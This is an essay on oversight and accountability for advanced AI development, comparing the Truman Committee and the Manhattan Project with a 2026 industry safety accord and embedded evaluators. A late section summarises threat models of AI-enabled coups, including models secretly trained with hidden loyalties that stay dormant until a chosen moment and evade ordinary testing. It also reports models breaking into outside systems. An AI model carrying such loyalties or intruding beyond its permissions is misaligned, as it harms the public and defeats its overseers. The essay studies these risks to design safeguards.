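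Even then, accountability makes some biases worse. People who expect to justify a prediction may give weight to irrelevant details because they try to use everything they were told. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" for failures such as the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and recommends that agencies test any new form of accountability in controlled trials.

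The leaders in Aschenbrenner's example would not meet most of these conditions. They would know that the President wanted to stay ahead of China, and they would have defended their programme for years before anyone questioned them. Asking them after the decision why they went ahead would mostly lead them to defend it better. A reviewer who questioned them before the decision, without revealing a preference, would be more likely to change it.

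Leaders can also answer for their results or for how they reached their decisions. When disasters are rare, results are a poor guide to how careful leaders were. Suppose careful leaders run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe with each major decision and careless leaders run a 3 per cent risk. After ten decisions, the careful leaders have a 90 per cent chance of having avoided catastrophe, and the careless ones have a 74 per cent chance. Someone who at first thought a group of leaders equally likely to be careful or careless should, after ten decisions without a catastrophe, put the chance that they are careful at only 55 per cent.

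*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that in most experiments, judging people on their process worked better than judging them on their results. People who expect to explain their method search for information more thoroughly, give more realistic probabilities and are less likely to keep funding a failing project. In one study, judging results worked better on tasks that people had to take in as a whole rather than analyse. Judging results can also push people to look for better methods when the approved ones are poor.

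The experiments may make process accountability look better than it is. Participants usually did not know which methods their judges would approve of, so they had to think about every likely objection. Real organisations tell their staff which procedures count as good, and following them can become a way to avoid blame. Patil and colleagues also suspect that the experimenters treated the two groups differently. People judged on their method often got an interview that implied respect for their reasoning, while some people judged on results got only a bonus. An AI programme that judged its safety staff by whether they had completed a fixed list of tests would use a form of process accountability that these experiments hardly examined.

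### A committee that looked and a project that nobody could look at

During the Second World War, the United States oversaw most of its war production in public but barely oversaw the atomic bomb project. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, toured Army building sites and found contractors wasting money. On 1 March 1941 the Senate set up a committee under him to investigate defence spending, with an initial budget of $15,000.

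Truman had read about a congressional committee that interfered with the Union's generals during the Civil War, and he kept his own committee away from strategy. It asked whether the country was getting usable weapons at a reasonable price. In 1942 it took up a complaint that the Navy's Bureau of Ships kept ordering its own design of tank landing boat, although the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins had a better one. Higgins's boat won a trial in rough water, and the Navy adopted it. In 1943 the committee reported that a Wright Aeronautical factory in Ohio was passing defective aircraft engines with the help of Army inspectors. The Army denied it, but its own investigation confirmed much of the report, and courts-martial later convicted three officers.

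The engine and boat cases are better evidence of the committee's value than the $10 billion to $15 billion that admirers credit it with saving. Nobody can check that figure, because it includes waste that officials avoided for fear of an investigation. In both cases, the organisation that had made the mistake was also judging the complaint, as the Bureau of Ordnance was with its torpedoes, until outsiders who could summon witnesses ended the dispute.

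The Manhattan Project got no such scrutiny. Wellerstein quotes Bush's warning to Roosevelt that defending the budget before Congress would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. When Truman asked in June 1943 about the land the Army was taking at Hanford, Stimson told him it belonged to a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. Truman tried again in March 1944, but Stimson refused to let his investigators in and called him a nuisance in his diary. Stimson briefed a handful of congressional leaders that year so that they would pass the budget and keep their colleagues quiet. Truman learned what Hanford was for only after he became President on 12 April 1945, and Stimson and Groves did not brief him fully until 25 April.

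By December 1942, the estimate of $148 million from earlier that year had grown to $400 million, which Wellerstein says Bush called "a serious figure". The project ended up costing about $2 billion and at its peak employed nearly one in every thousand Americans. So much of the engineering was unsettled in 1942 that even an honest estimate could easily have been wrong by a factor of five, so secrecy did not cause most of the growth. But because of secrecy, nearly everyone who approved each increase already wanted the bomb.

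The Manhattan Project's leaders expected to answer for the money later. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who coordinated war production for the White House, warned Roosevelt that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism" and suggested an outside review by a few scientists. Stimson persuaded Roosevelt that they did not need one. Jack Madigan, a War Department adviser, reportedly joked that if the project succeeded nobody would investigate it, and if it failed nobody would investigate anything else. Being accountable only for results gave the leaders a personal reason to produce a bomb before the war ended.

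Public hearings on Hanford would have told Germany and Japan what the Americans were building, but Truman's committee already held many of its sessions in private. The Senate could have cleared a few members and a small technical staff to examine the project, instead of choosing between a public hearing and funding it without scrutiny.

### From deterring Germany to bombing Japan

The Manhattan Project is also the standard example of mission creep, the drift of a programme from its original purpose to another that nobody formally approved. Wellerstein writes that the bomb was originally meant as a deterrent, in case Germany built one. Officials gradually came to assume that they would use it whether or not the enemy had one, and the enemy they had in mind changed from Germany to Japan.

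The target began to shift from Germany to Japan as early as May 1943, when the Military Policy Committee discussed where to drop the first bomb and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. Its members thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans would from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". Two months later Groves's investigators had proof that Germany was far from a bomb, and no one in authority asked whether the project still had a purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left that December because the German threat had gone. Historians usually count him as the only scientist to leave for that reason.

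The Interim Committee came closest to a formal review, but its members largely assumed that the United States would use the bomb. The physicist Ernest Lawrence recalled that some of them discussed a harmless demonstration for about ten minutes over lunch on 31 May 1945. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, changed his mind later in June and asked for two or three days' warning. By Wellerstein's count, fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb.

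Stimson gave a different account in 1947. He wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the President or any other responsible official suggest that the United States should not use the bomb in the war. If so, the leaders had always meant to build a weapon and use it, and their purpose did not change, but many of the scientists had understood the programme's purpose differently when they joined. On either account, nobody was required to reconsider that purpose as the programme went on.

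The order creating an AI programme could state its purpose and list the discoveries that would require a new decision, such as finding that the rival has stopped or is years further behind than expected. Under such an order, the papers from Strasbourg would have gone to Roosevelt in November 1944 for a decision on whether to continue. He would probably have chosen to continue, since the country was still at war with Japan, but he would have made the choice himself and his reasons would have been recorded.

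### The White House Accord

The government of 2026 had no AI programme of its own to oversee, and it left the companies largely to oversee themselves. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies agreed to what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
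- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, to which all the others report

The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that laws may follow. Trump called it morally binding. Basu reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

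The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies then accepted. By 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting. A company can meet all these deadlines without completing an audit, because there is no deadline for finishing one.

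The accord also leaves open who decides what a good audit is. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will help write the rules for judging themselves. Each also chooses its own auditor and, by default, pays for the work. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested that arrangement among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants broke the limit for soot and dust, but independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For some plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Alignment is much harder to measure than soot, so an auditor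 of AI companies who wanted to please a client could more easily do so without telling an obvious lie.

Executives can also ignore an internal team's warnings. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. The accord tries to address this by having auditors report to a board committee as well as to management. Whether that works depends on the committee having the time and expertise to understand a report, and on directors being willing to overrule a chief executive in the middle of a race.

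In October the administration's task force also told the companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". To act on that warning, the task force would have to rely on its members' other powers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

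Anthropic went further than the accord required. On 15 October it announced that it was giving a team from METR the kind of access employees have, and that METR would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence behind them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that evidence and tell the public what they conclude. Under Anthropic's criteria, they should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money.

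Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove confidential details. This arrangement was first tested three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

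This is much better than silence, because readers at least know that something is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR to oversee Anthropic. He says METR has too few staff, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR had written earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not mean to claim it had audited anything or was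 providing meaningful oversight.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May partly answers the charge that METR is too friendly. The charge that it lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, an AI company can remove the people evaluating it.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. During an intelligence explosion, a delay of a few weeks could mean that a warning about a model came out after its successor was in use.

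### Audit by agreement or by law

| | Who hears the explanation | Who reviews the decision | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman Committee | The public, except in closed sessions | Senators who could summon witnesses | Bad publicity, changed contracts, sometimes prosecution |
| Manhattan Project | The President and a few officials | A committee that was helping to run the project | Nothing agreed in advance |
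| White House Accord | Auditors and a committee of the company's board | The same people | Whatever the board decides |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR, and the public after redactions | METR | Nothing that METR can impose |

Model testing changes quickly, which is one argument for the voluntary approach. A law that named particular tests in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that soon had unintended effects. Companies may also show more to an evaluator they invited than to an inspector who could punish them.

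Kupor and other officials also think existing law gives the accord some force. If an auditor tells a board that a model is dangerous and the company tells its investors otherwise, it may be liable for misleading them. But securities law protects investors from false statements, not the public from dangerous models, so a company that discloses the danger can carry on. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus already warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

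The argument for a law is that companies are least likely to keep a promise when keeping it is hardest, as Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause suggests. A law would also bind companies that never signed a voluntary commitment, let someone other than the audited company choose the auditor, and set a penalty for violations. After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies and set standards for them, and those standards can change without a new act of Congress. A similar law for AI could specify who audits, who sees the report and how long the company has to respond, and leave the tests and methods to people who keep up with the research.

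None of this would settle who audits a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the team that monitors risks from the people who manage them, which removes one conflict of interest, but that team and the internal auditors would still work inside the project. Someone outside it would have to see the auditors' reports before the President's office edited them. The most natural choice is a congressional committee with security clearance and its own technical staff.

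### A small command with a loyal workforce

The oversight described so far addresses the risk that leaders make mistakes, but they might also use the programme to take or keep power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) point out that anyone seizing power has historically needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep services running. Those people can refuse, but if AI systems can do their jobs, a very small group could seize power without them.

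Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If AI does most of the officers' work and the plot needs only three people, the chance rises to 73 per cent. In reality the officers' decisions would not be independent, since they watch what others do, but a smaller plot still gives fewer people the opportunity to stop it.

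Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law or the institution. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the loyalty might then pass to later models that the first one helped to build. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, company executives and military officers could be tempted.

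A secret government programme makes the last route more likely, because its aim is a capability nobody else has. It also puts the head of state, the armed forces and the best AI models in one chain of command. Leaving the work with private companies avoids that combination but gives executives the opportunity instead. Several companies with similar capabilities are safer in this respect than one far ahead, although models of racing suggest that close competition makes companies less careful about alignment.

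The paper proposes remedies for the three routes. Developers and governments would agree on rules for whom the models obey, and train the models to refuse to help with a coup. Outside auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties, and tight internal security would make it hard for one person to alter a model unnoticed. Groups such as Congress, the courts and independent evaluators would have access to the most capable systems, so that no faction had a monopoly. Armed forces would avoid relying on one developer's models for everything.

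The first of these raises the dispute over "any lawful use". A model that refuses to help with a coup has a veto over some of its commander's orders. Hegseth's formula does not rule out such a refusal in principle, because a coup is not lawful. The difficulty comes when a President says that an order is legal, his lawyers agree, and a court will not rule for weeks. An officer given such an order can delay, ask for it in writing or resign. The programme would have to decide in advance what a model does in that situation and publish the rule, because a secret rule could just as easily require the model to obey.

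Auditors would also need far more access than any had in 2026. A hidden loyalty could be designed to stay inactive until a particular moment, so a test of ordinary behaviour would not reveal it. To check properly, auditors would need to examine the training data and the record of who changed what. Anthropic withheld this kind of material from METR's readers on commercial grounds.

The likelihood of an AI-enabled coup is hard to estimate. No AI system in 2026 could replace an army, and a plotter would still have to get millions of people to accept the result. Rival institutions would also have capable AI, unless the programme had taken it all. These obstacles are a reason to write the rules early, because people who already hold such power have little interest in limiting it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the geopolitics division of a government project to prepare response plans for an internal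 power grab, stolen weights or a military threat. If the people grabbing power ran the project, that division would be working for them, so someone outside the project would also need copies of the plan and the authority to carry it out.

### How emergency powers end

Laws that grant emergency powers often include an expiry date. The First War Powers Act of December 1941, which let Roosevelt reorganise the government and its contracts, was to lapse six months after the war. Such dates work less well when an emergency has no clear end. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, which takes only a notice. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its provisions to expire at the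 end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months after that date.

An expiry date is stronger if the powers lapse unless Congress votes to extend them. A year is a long time in AI development, so a programme with special powers might need a vote every three months, with a new estimate of the rival's progress each time.

Later inquiries need records. In 1973 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, ordered the destruction of the files on MKUltra, a programme that had included drugging people without their knowledge. Senators investigating in 1977 had to rely largely on financial papers that had survived because the agency stored them elsewhere. An AI programme could lose its records without anyone ordering it, since billions of agent decisions are expensive to store and models go out of use within months. It should keep the test results, the objections and the reasons for each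 major decision, with a copy outside the control of the people who made the decisions. It could also keep frozen copies of its models. Investigators could then give an old model the same information again and see what it advised, whereas those who investigated the Challenger launch could not put Lund back in the conference call. Each frozen copy would need the same protection from theft as the newest model.

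The handover of atomic energy shows how much depends on who writes the law for peacetime. The Interim Committee's draft, known as the May-Johnson bill, reached Congress in October 1945. It would have created a part-time commission with broad powers, allowed serving officers to sit on it, and set severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. The War Department wanted the bill passed quickly, and the House committee at first allowed one day of hearings. Scientists from the project went to Washington to protest, and the bill stalled. Wellerstein blames the bill's insulated, military character. He also finds that haste and secrecy had left the country without a coherent policy on atomic energy at home or abroad.

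Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative in December, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Five full-time civilians, subject to Senate confirmation, took over the project's laboratories, factories and bombs at the start of 1947. A joint committee of Congress gained the right to be kept "fully and currently informed", which Truman had lacked as a senator. Secrecy continued under the act, which made information about atomic weapons secret wherever it came from, stopped sharing it even with Britain, and allowed the death penalty for passing secrets in order to harm the United States. The delay also weakened the American programme, as many scientists left while Congress argued. Wellerstein describes the programme as languishing until the late 1940s.

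Congress had those ten months because the war was over and everyone knew about the bomb. A superintelligence programme might still be secret when it succeeded, and its leaders would then hold a system that could help them stay in charge. The law that creates such a programme would therefore need to specify from the start which event or date ends the programme, who then takes custody of the weights, and which of its powers expire.
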